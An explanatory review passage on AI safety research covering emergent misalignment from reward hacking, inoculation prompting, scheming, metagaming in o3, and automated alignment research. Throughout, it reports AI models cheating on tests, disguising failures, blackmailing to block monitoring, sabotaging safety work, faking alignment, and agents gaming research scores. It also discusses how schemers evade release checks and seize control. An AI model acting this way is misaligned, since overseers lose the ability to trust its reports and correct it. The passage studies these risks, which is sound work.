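Bowkis and colleagues reply that the fuzzy tasks that models now do well, such as writing, are mostly ones that people can judge. Developers can train models to write with human feedback or the model's own criticism, so good writing doesn't have to come from training on mathematics. If that is why models write well, their writing gives no reason to expect success on research conclusions, where human feedback is unreliable.

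Both explanations predict good essays, so good essays can't show which one is right. A better test would use a fuzzy task that experts can judge but developers have never used in training. Greenblatt's impression that current models barely try on conceptual work is some evidence against Amodei's view, but Amodei is mainly predicting what broader training will do.

Amodei's argument is also more about ability than honesty. A model that became good at planning Mars missions might still fail to mention a weakness in its plan, and its greater ability could help it hide the weakness.

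### Cheating carries over too

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else models learn when they learn to cheat. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating, in a setting close to the one Anthropic uses to train its actual models. The models received hints about the available cheats and reasoned in writing before answering. The grader did not see this reasoning.

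As Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise the results in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to cheat at programming also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that further safety training on conversations eliminated the misbehaviour on tests that resembled conversations, but left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent. A developer who used only the conversational tests would have concluded that good behaviour had carried over.

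Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could earn the reward only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They then put it in situations where it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or invent a violation by a colleague to expand its own role. Misbehaviour rose at about the time the model learned to cheat, with no such rise in runs where it never learned to.

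These cheats were blatant, and the hints described them. A model that learned to omit failed runs from its reports, without recognising this as cheating, might not change as broadly. The experiments show that cheating can spread, but they don't show how far ordinary overselling spreads.

### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training instructions so that they allow or even request the unwanted behaviour. Developers use normal instructions after training. The model may still cheat during training, but it can learn that it was following instructions rather than that it is the kind of system that cheats. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

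Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. It learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were about as low as those of models that had never learned to. They also mention another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that learned by imitating examples. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by returning its expected answer. A model trained with an added instruction to write code that works only on that test cheated less after training, and wrote correct programs more often, than a model trained without the instruction.

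The wording of the instruction mattered a lot. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had higher ratings in the training data. An instruction that described this pattern precisely helped more than a vague one, and instructions that named the wrong pattern did much worse. This is a problem for tasks that are hard to evaluate, because developers often don't know which flaws their graders reward. A general instruction to write whatever scores highest would cover unknown flaws, but it might work less well because it is vague.

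The misbehaviour can also return. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that their models rarely misbehaved by default but did so readily when told "You are evil". Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions could also trigger misbehaviour if they resembled the training instructions.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that the after-effects were weaker in conditions closer to Anthropic's. When GPT-4.1 saw the inoculation prompt again, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's outputs, but 11.6% after training on its own. Training on written reasoning as well as answers also weakened the after-effects. These differences may explain why the method worked well for Anthropic, but the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

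Jose and Stastny tried to make inoculation permanent by first training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. A model's stated views about cheating may therefore poorly predict how further training will change it.

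### How could anyone tell?

Developers can confirm that honesty has carried over to the true task only if they can evaluate the task itself, and they chose a proxy because they couldn't evaluate it.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways out of this circle. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict what a policy will learn from a proxy without testing it on the true task. Or they could evaluate the true task with better oversight, such as debate or splitting the task into parts. Developers could then train on the true task directly, but it may take less work to train on the proxy and use the slower oversight only to check the results. A few hundred careful checks would take far less work than grading hundreds of thousands of attempts. The policy would also have less chance to learn what the checkers miss, as long as the outcomes of the checks were never used as rewards.

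For now, developers can run partial tests on work with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training models on different proxies, then comparing how well the models do on research that people finished after the models' training data ended. The comparison could show which proxies teach research skills, and developers could use the original logs to check whether a model misreports the evidence.

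Burns and colleagues suggest looking for signs of good generalisation that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. A model should give consistent answers when a question is reworded, and should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. Inconsistent answers would reveal a problem, but consistent answers can still be wrong, or be what people want to hear.

Developers could test honesty more directly with tasks that appear uncheckable but have a hidden record. For example, they could give a model an open-ended research project, secretly log every run, and measure what share of its failures it reports. If it reported nearly all its failures on checkable programming tasks but a much smaller share on the research project, its honesty probably depended on whether it expected a check.

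Such a test has to include the cues the model responds to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. A model's honesty could similarly depend on small signs that someone will check its work, such as a visible test file, and a developer who doesn't know which signs matter could easily leave them in place.

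Developers could also measure honesty at ten levels of difficulty, as the easy-to-hard study did for accuracy. If models reported a smaller share of their failures as tasks got harder, developers would have little reason to trust them on tasks beyond the hardest level. If the share held steady, developers could more reasonably expect honesty on slightly harder tasks of the same kind.

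## Where the advantage remains, does it make scheming more likely?

The advantage probably does make scheming more likely, but no more than it favours milder motives for gaming. When disguised failures earn more reward than admitted ones, training works against honesty. The reward is the same whether a model disguises failures out of habit, to get a high score, or to gain power later. The kind of model that results depends on other things, including how much extra reasoning scheming takes and which models developers choose to release.

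### The argument from selection

The argument draws on Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Carlsmith's report on scheming, and the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025 to predict which motives training will strengthen.

1. On some tasks, a policy that games the grader earns more reward than one that does the intended work and reports its failures.
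2. Training strengthens whatever inside the model produced the higher-scoring attempts. Motives that lead to gaming therefore gain influence over the model's behaviour, and honest motives lose it.
3. Scheming is one of the motives that lead to gaming, because a model that wants power later may need high scores now.
4. Where gaming pays, training therefore makes scheming more likely than it would be if honest work earned the most.

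Cotra doubts that better grading would reverse this. In her scenario, a company trains a model on human feedback and then hires more thoughtful graders. The model now gets more reward by learning the new graders' weaknesses. Even if the company removed every situation in which deception scored higher, an honest model would only match the score of one that games the grader, because the gaming model would behave honestly whenever honesty scored best. Scheming is therefore possible without any reward advantage.

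She concludes that training of this kind would more likely than not end in an AI takeover if it keeps working as models grow and companies race ahead with only obvious precautions. She assumes the racing and the weak precautions to simplify the argument, not as predictions.

### What the advantage selects

A *reward-seeker* wants reward for its own sake. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 proposal, uses the term *fitness-seekers* for both reward-seekers and models that want something close to reward, such as being in use after training. It contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers and with models that are bundles of habits that happen to do well in training. The table compares these motives with honesty, assuming that each model has learned what its graders miss.

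| Motive | Checkable tasks | Uncheckable tasks | Behaviour checks before release | Effect of the reward advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest worker | Does the work | Does the work, admits failures | Passes | Against |
| Bundle of habits | Does the work, may still oversell it | Disguises failures | Fails if a test triggers a bad habit | In favour |
| Reward-seeker | Does the work if cheating wouldn't score better | Disguises failures | Passes if it expects good behaviour to score well | In favour |
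| Schemer | Does the work if cheating wouldn't score better | Disguises failures | Passes if it expects that to bring power later | In favour |

Suppose honest motives produce 70% of a model's attempts, habits 20%, reward-seeking 7% and scheming 3%. With the earlier pass rates, honest attempts pass 42% of the time and the others 72%. If each round of training changes a motive's share in proportion to its pass rate, then after five rounds honest motives produce about 14% of attempts, habits 58%, reward-seeking 20% and scheming 9%. Scheming's share has almost tripled, but so have the shares of habits and reward-seeking, and habits still produce nearly seven times as many attempts as scheming.

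The final ratio between the three gaming motives depends entirely on their starting shares, which are invented and can't be worked out from the reward advantage.

### What chooses between the other motives

Carlsmith lists three prerequisites for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to optimise. It must also believe that high reward now will bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. A reward-seeker needs only the first, and a model that has only learned a bundle of habits needs none.

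A model might hold that belief because it expects good performance to protect its goals from change. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work. He imagines someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. They might end up obsessed with bricks, or at least preferring different charities. A schemer's goal also has to survive until some model can escape or take over, which could be several generations later.

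On the other hand, many different goals could lead to scheming. A reward-seeker has to want reward, whereas a schemer could want paperclips, staples or universal happiness and behave identically in training. Carlsmith calls this the counting argument. He concludes only that there are enough ways to end up with a schemer to take the possibility seriously. He doesn't infer that training will probably produce one, because the number of possible goals doesn't determine which one training selects. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still go to the Mexican one.

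Strong selection could also outweigh the greater number of schemer-like goals. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ of them for every other suitable goal, 100 training updates would be enough if each halved the remaining options in the direction away from schemers. The likelihood of scheming therefore depends heavily on whether training works for or against schemers.

Simplicity slightly favours schemers. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so training can produce one that takes little of the model's capacity to represent. But Carlsmith estimates that a concept as complex as honesty takes up at most a millionth of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal would save very little.

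Schemers are at a disadvantage because they need extra reasoning to work out that they should perform well and to keep checking whether it is time to stop pretending. If a model can take 10,000 sequential steps before each output, and deciding to play along uses ten of them, scheming takes up 0.1% of its computation. That is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved by having a simple goal, although the two shares aren't directly comparable. Even a small disadvantage can matter over long training. In the example above, if scheming attempts passed 1% less often than other gaming attempts, the ratio of scheming to other gaming would fall by about 5% in five rounds and 63% in a hundred. But a schemer that had learned to pursue reward automatically might avoid most of the extra reasoning.

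Changing the graders probably favours explicit gaming over habits. A habit of adding tick marks stops raising the score once graders learn to ignore them, while a reward-seeker or a schemer can work out what the new graders reward. Developers who keep improving their graders may therefore weaken the crudest habits but strengthen reward-seeking and scheming.

### Which models survive the developer's choice?

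Developers also choose finished models and training methods partly by how well the models behave in use. Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, argues that this favours models that game their training but don't visibly misbehave in ordinary work. A schemer fits this description because it has reason to score highly in training and to look as good as possible afterwards.

Suppose a company has ten candidate models, of which six have bad habits, two are reward-seekers, one is a schemer and one is honest. Release tests reject five of the models with bad habits and one reward-seeker. The schemer is now one of four candidates instead of one of ten, and the honest model's chances have improved just as much. The tests therefore partly undo the reward advantage's effect on honesty, but they can't distinguish the honest model from the schemer.

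Punishing bad behaviour can have a similar effect. Cotra expects that if a company caught its model in a failed attempt to seize control and simply gave that behaviour a large negative reward, the model would learn to be more patient. Future warning signs would then be rarer and harder to interpret.

Anders, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, weighs these pressures and considers models that want reward within the episode the most likely outcome, because reinforcement learning favours them. Anders thinks models that seek reward to protect longer-term goals are moderately likely, and that developers' own choices favour them.

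In 2023, Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained with standard methods on long, real-world tasks, assuming the model pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He called the number a gut estimate, and it covers every route to scheming, not just the reward advantage. All these arguments also omit two possibilities raised in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. A model's reflection on its own aims may shape them more than selection does, and its motives may keep changing while it is in use once models have better memory and can influence each other.

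### The case for something milder

Current models' behaviour looks more like habit than scheming. Greenblatt attributes the overselling mostly to habits and motivated reasoning, not intentional sabotage. The models also readily admit it when he asks, which is evidence against scheming because a schemer would seem to have a reason to keep lying.

This is good evidence about today's models, but the confessions are weaker evidence than they seem. Developers rarely retrain a model because it admitted to skipping a test, so a schemer would risk little by admitting it, while a lie that the user could check might lose it more trust. Greenblatt also says the model as a whole could be more misaligned than the persona that answers his questions.

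A more general objection is that a reward-seeker can get the whole reward advantage without any plan for the future, so turning it into a schemer would not increase its reward. The change would also have to happen through many tiny adjustments to the weights, each of which improved the reward, and Carlsmith regards this as a serious difficulty.

However, a schemer could also arise in a different order. A model might acquire a long-term goal early in training because the goal happened to produce good work. At that stage, training can still penalise the goal if it lowers reward. Once the model understood how training works, it could protect the goal by gaming the graders and hiding the goal when necessary, and training would then no longer select against it. This becomes more plausible if developers train models on long projects, such as making money for a company over the next year.

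### Do models learn to think about grading?

Reward-seekers and schemers both have to think about what graders want. Evidence published in 2026 suggests that training aimed only at capabilities can teach models to do this.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the prompt contains an instruction and a hint that answering with an odd number will score well. The hint appears in a field with a name such as "reward", and following it means disobeying the instruction. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from capability training with the finished product. The wording of the instruction had a large effect, but the late version consistently followed the hint more often than the other two.

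The model didn't exploit the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss", and as training went on it became more likely to exploit fields called "score" or "grade", so it wasn't simply doing whatever the prompt drew attention to. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable, the version from late in training decoded it by reasoning alone and still followed it.

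The late version still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or when warned that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed. It often treated the warning as a bluff. The model was somewhat sensitive to the stated chance of an audit but sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain.

In the comments, one reader took this as a sign of reward-seeking, because a coherent schemer would not reveal itself over such an obvious trick. One of the researchers disagreed, replying that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the testers wanted it to find the hint. It had not yet had any safety training, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. It could also reasonably expect that developers wouldn't do expensive retraining over a toy test. The researcher doubted that this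 model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, since it couldn't manage long tasks, but thought nobody could currently tell whether it sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The researchers made the toy test after noticing a wider pattern, described in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). *Metagaming* is their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. During o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also increased on a test where reasoning length hardly changed. More recent training runs have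 shown similar increases.

The alignment training that followed had mixed effects. On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or just to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. On another test, where the model learns that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports a separate experiment in which further capability training on models that had already had safety training increased their reasoning about reward again, but it does not study this in depth.

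Metagaming isn't the same as scheming, and OpenAI says it does no harm by itself. The researchers found no sign that the model had adopted a villainous persona. The reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on LessWrong, questions OpenAI's interpretation of its transcripts.

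The main weakness of this evidence that a reward advantage leads to scheming is that observed reward hacking stayed very low throughout this part of o3's training, even as the model reasoned more about grading. Such reasoning can also help on perfectly checkable tasks, for example by prompting a model to account for hidden tests of its program. A better test would train two copies of a model, one with reliable graders and one with graders that miss disguised failures. If only the second copy learned to put grading hints above instructions, the reward advantage would be the likely cause.

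### From sloppy work to takeover

Greenblatt sketches five possible futures and expects reality to be a blend of them. In "Slopolis", even very capable AIs do poor work that looks good on tasks that experts struggle to judge. In "Hackistan", AIs cheat blatantly and in increasingly sophisticated ways, and people often discover the cheating afterwards but can't get rid of it. In "Schemeria", it is clear that AIs often have long-term goals of their own, perhaps because developers have caught them trying to run outside human control. In "Lurkville", AIs have such goals but are waiting, and nobody has caught them. In "Easyland", good behaviour has carried over from training and the AIs aren't scheming.

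Lurkville and Easyland look the same from the outside. People could tell them apart only if they were confident that the AIs couldn't scheme without getting caught.

At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt expected something like Hackistan. By April 2026, he thought Slopolis more likely around the time AIs take over all AI research and development. He doesn't expect scheming to dominate by then if models still do their complicated reasoning in readable text and have no large hidden memory. But he thinks developers will probably change at least one of these conditions before then, in which case he would worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville.

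But a takeover doesn't require scheming. A model might only want its projects to count as successes. While people control the ratings, it can get high ones by doing good work or hiding its failures. If it became powerful enough, it could get them more reliably by seizing the computers that store the ratings or threatening the people who enter them. It would then have to stop anyone from changing the ratings back. In Cotra's scenario, this becomes possible after a company puts huge numbers of copies of the model to work on research and its staff can no longer follow what the copies are doing.

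The training on real use discussed earlier could push models in this direction, and Greenblatt warns that they might learn to tamper with the training code. Other AIs might warn people about this, but people wouldn't necessarily be able to stop it. A desire for success could also grow into a longer-term ambition while the model is in use, or lead it to help other AIs or people who promise to reward it once they have power.

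Today's habits would have to change a lot before this could happen. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a bundle of habits tuned to training tasks is unlikely to produce a competent plan for something unprecedented, whereas a coherent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in many ways but could still disempower humans, so evidence that current models aren't scheming doesn't rule out this route. Developers would also need to know whether scattered habits are turning into a general aim, and tests like the toy environment are an early attempt to find out.

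### Avoiding the tasks or training on them less

If no grader is good enough, developers can leave the tasks that are hardest to grade out of training, so that disguised failures on them earn no reward. But companies want to sell this kind of work, so the model will still face these tasks in deployment. Developers also can't always separate them from the checkable parts of a project.

Developers could instead train on these tasks but stop sooner. In the example with four motives, stopping after two rounds instead of five would leave honest motives with about 44% of attempts instead of 14%, and scheming with about 6% instead of 9%. But the model would learn less real skill, and the extra reasoning that scheming requires would put it at less of a disadvantage. Carlsmith points out that small disadvantages like this one matter less when training leaves a lot of room for imperfect performance.

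Developers can also accept weaker performance to make scheming in particular harder. Carlsmith suggests shorter tasks, which give a model less reason to develop long-term goals, and tight limits on time or computing, which make extra reasoning a greater disadvantage. Developers could also require models to plan in text that people can read, and set more convincing traps, so that a schemer would struggle to tell a trap from a real chance to escape. These measures don't stop a model from disguising failures out of habit, and a company that accepts weaker performance may lose customers to one that doesn't.

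Developers lose the least by leaving out tasks where disguised failures pass as often as real successes, because the reward on those tasks gives a gaming model no incentive to improve. The decision is harder when disguised failures pass 60% of the time and real successes 90%, because training on those tasks still builds some skill. Developers could estimate these rates using planted flaws and start by dropping the types of task where the two rates are closest.

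## What if the work nobody can check is safety research?

AI developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research that determines whether later, more capable systems are safe. If people can't tell sound safety research from research that only looks sound, a company could release a dangerous system while believing it was safe. AI agents have so far done well on safety problems with a numerical score, but experts rejected their work on two open-ended research questions.

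The plan's main attraction is speed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, also thinks people will have to hand over nearly all safety research once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, because the only good alternative would be to gain a lot more time.

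### How safety research could fail without sabotage

In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, today's AI agents work with people to make the next system safe and to produce an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (in the paper's broad sense of covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the company releases that system, which then helps to assess its own successor.

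Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden objective, working with careful people, could produce a reassuring safety assessment that contains a serious mistake nobody catches. They set aside two other ways the chain could break. An agent could sabotage the research, or the developers might find no way to make the next system safe, though they would then at least know that they had failed.

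At first, people would make the most important judgements, such as whether the experiments cover enough situations. But even routine work involves judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret ambiguous results. Later, agents would design the tests and metrics, while people acted more like a funding body reading the results of its grants. A flaw in one metric would then affect every study that used it.

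### Does human science have the same problems?

Nobody can measure alignment directly, because that would mean giving a powerful system a real chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how well the results predict how the system will behave in real use.

Human scientists also rely on indirect measurements, which can mislead them. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), a reader describes two conflicting figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The reader thinks one experiment actually measured how quickly the chemicals leave the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would only give the same two numbers again. Carlsmith replies that biologists could still test the reader's explanation with further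 experiments. Safety researchers can do the same with weak models, but they can't safely run the decisive experiment on a powerful one.

Review is a weak filter in human science too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, which suggest that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Science can tolerate this because other researchers later build on a result and find out whether it holds. But when an AI does the research, its training may already have selected for mistakes that reviewers miss. Human authors also learn what reviewers like, but from perhaps a few dozen reviews, whereas training can use hundreds of thousands of grades.

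Some AI mistakes may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. Researchers can learn to look for new kinds of error, and once somebody notices the file name, a program can search every project for similar names. But this helps only with errors that somebody has noticed, and each new model may introduce others.

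More research can also mean that a larger share of errors gets through review. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours a year, one report in ten contains a serious error, and a ten-hour review catches 80% of these errors while a half-hour review catches 20%. With 100 reports a year, each gets ten hours, and 2 flawed reports get through, about 2% of those approved. With 2,000 reports, each gets half an hour, and 160 flawed reports get through, about 8% of those approved. Something similar has already happened in human science, where Kirgis and colleagues say that rapid growth in submissions to AI conferences has left many papers with inexperienced or non-expert reviewers.

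Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original research's conclusions, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People would have much less to read. But if the original conclusions were wrong, studies that led to the same wrong conclusions would score well.

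The most important difference from ordinary science is that safety researchers may not get a second chance. Physicists who believed in the aether wasted effort, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovered the mistake. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives the example of aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had been checking autopilots against the specification, and outside researchers had to introduce ideas such as "mode confusion", in which pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. Engineers could learn from the crashes, but people might not be able to correct their mistake after an AI system had taken control.

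For now, safety researchers can learn by trial and error. Current models are mostly too weak to cause a catastrophe, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that the models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch. The argument applies fully only to systems that could do irreversible harm, and developers may not know in advance which system will be the first. A long chain of assessments could also be likely to contain a mistake even if each assessment were fairly reliable. If each had an independent 5% chance of containing a disastrous error, the chance of at least one such error in ten assessments would be about 40%.

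### Safety research with a score

Wen and colleagues tested AI agents on the weak-to-strong problem described earlier, in which a strong student model learns from a weaker supervisor. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the student does as well as a model trained on correct answers.

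The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The result was weaker outside the original task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be noise. They tried only one method, with a simple way of scoring, so a better attempt might do more.

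The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents kept finding new tricks after each fix. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so the 0.97 may partly reflect tuning to the test.

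Anthropic says the problem it chose was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. But that score depends on correct answers, which people supervising work they can't grade would not have. The agents found a good method with the help of an answer key. It is less clear that the method would work where none exists, and its uneven transfer to other tasks is a reason for doubt.

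Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, applied each one to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. If b is the model's original score on a benchmark and s its score after training, the share of the possible improvement is

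(s − b) / (1 − b)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark score fails to rise, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to succeed. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also usually helped in a separate audit, in which an AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

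For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. At $4 an hour for each agent, running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding training. One human proposal could cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour for eight hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

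The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, although the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Here the agent was optimising the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

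These are real achievements, but people had already decided what to measure, which is the part that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. Nobody can build a benchmark for a problem that nobody has noticed. The deception benchmarks, for instance, test whether a model states something it knows to be false, so a model could do well on them and still leave four failed runs out of a report. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on problems that appear only when a model works for days, because each experiment would take much longer.

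### Research that experts had to judge

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions without a score, taken from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper's central question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other's was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

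They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including finding and fixing faults in their computing systems and running hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents abandoned these after small tests on unsuitable data and never returned to a more ambitious approach. In one project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

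AI reviewers also regularly criticized the agents' work and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different agent system, had similar problems, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

| Study | Task | What decided success | Result |
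|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Train a strong model with a weak supervisor | A score based on correct answers | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for two people |
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce ten known problems in small models | Benchmarks and an automated audit | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Write a conference paper on an open question | Judgement by the original authors | Both papers rejected |

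The agents that beat the human proposals and those that wrote the rejected papers both ran on Opus 4.8, so better models alone don't explain the contrast. But the tasks differed in other ways, since a conference paper has to contribute something original and a training method only has to work. Kirgis and colleagues studied just two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge could have influenced the study. They plan to repeat it with newer models.

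The rejected papers are also weak evidence for the undetected-errors argument, because the experts saw at once that they were poor. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the results didn't support them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case.

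This is more encouraging than Greenblatt's experience with similar models. However, the study counted only deceptive claims as reward hacking, and some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was a similar fault. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, so a safety team reading hundreds of reports on unfamiliar topics would be in a much weaker position to judge them. One AI review tool had recommended accepting early drafts.

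### Will companies fix the problem for commercial reasons?

Companies lose money if their models oversell careless work, and the same fault slows down their own AI research. Greenblatt expects these incentives to help, but mostly with work that is fairly easy to check. Companies might collect better training data for valuable tasks, or organise their research around metrics that agents are good at improving. Either way, models could become excellent at building more capable AI but remain poor at conceptual safety research.

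Better oversight methods for tasks on which experts mostly agree would help with some safety research, but he doesn't think they would justify handing over all of it. General methods for making good behaviour carry over to new tasks would probably solve most of the problem if models weren't scheming, but only very strong methods would do much to prevent scheming.

Greenblatt thinks overselling currently harms safety research only modestly more than other AI research. He expects the gap to widen as models improve and companies fix the faults that matter most commercially. Developers would then need a more capable model to get the same amount of useful safety work, and that model would be more dangerous if it were scheming.

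He therefore advises safety researchers to focus on work that is very hard to check, and to develop tests of how well models do it. Fixing faults in ordinary software work could mainly make AI companies more successful, which he considers harmful because it would speed up AI development. The companies would probably have fixed those faults anyway.

### Delegating the research in stages

Carlsmith is more hopeful because much of safety research doesn't depend on expert opinion alone. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. Agents could then use that research to make the remaining work easier to evaluate. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* says agents could do a huge amount of work on scalable oversight, on how training generalises and on detecting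 scheming.

Carlsmith reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal methods don't help much to evaluate. Einstein's theory of relativity required a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith expects companies to make AI good at conceptual thinking that can be tested this way, since biology and physics need it. He thinks much alignment research is similar to those fields, but the rest resembles philosophy or predicting the distant future, which people have been worse at judging.

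The weak-to-strong experiment is an early attempt at the first stage of such a plan. Anthropic hopes a method that works across many fields could train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. The best method so far scored only half as well on programming as on mathematics, so it is not ready to train such agents.

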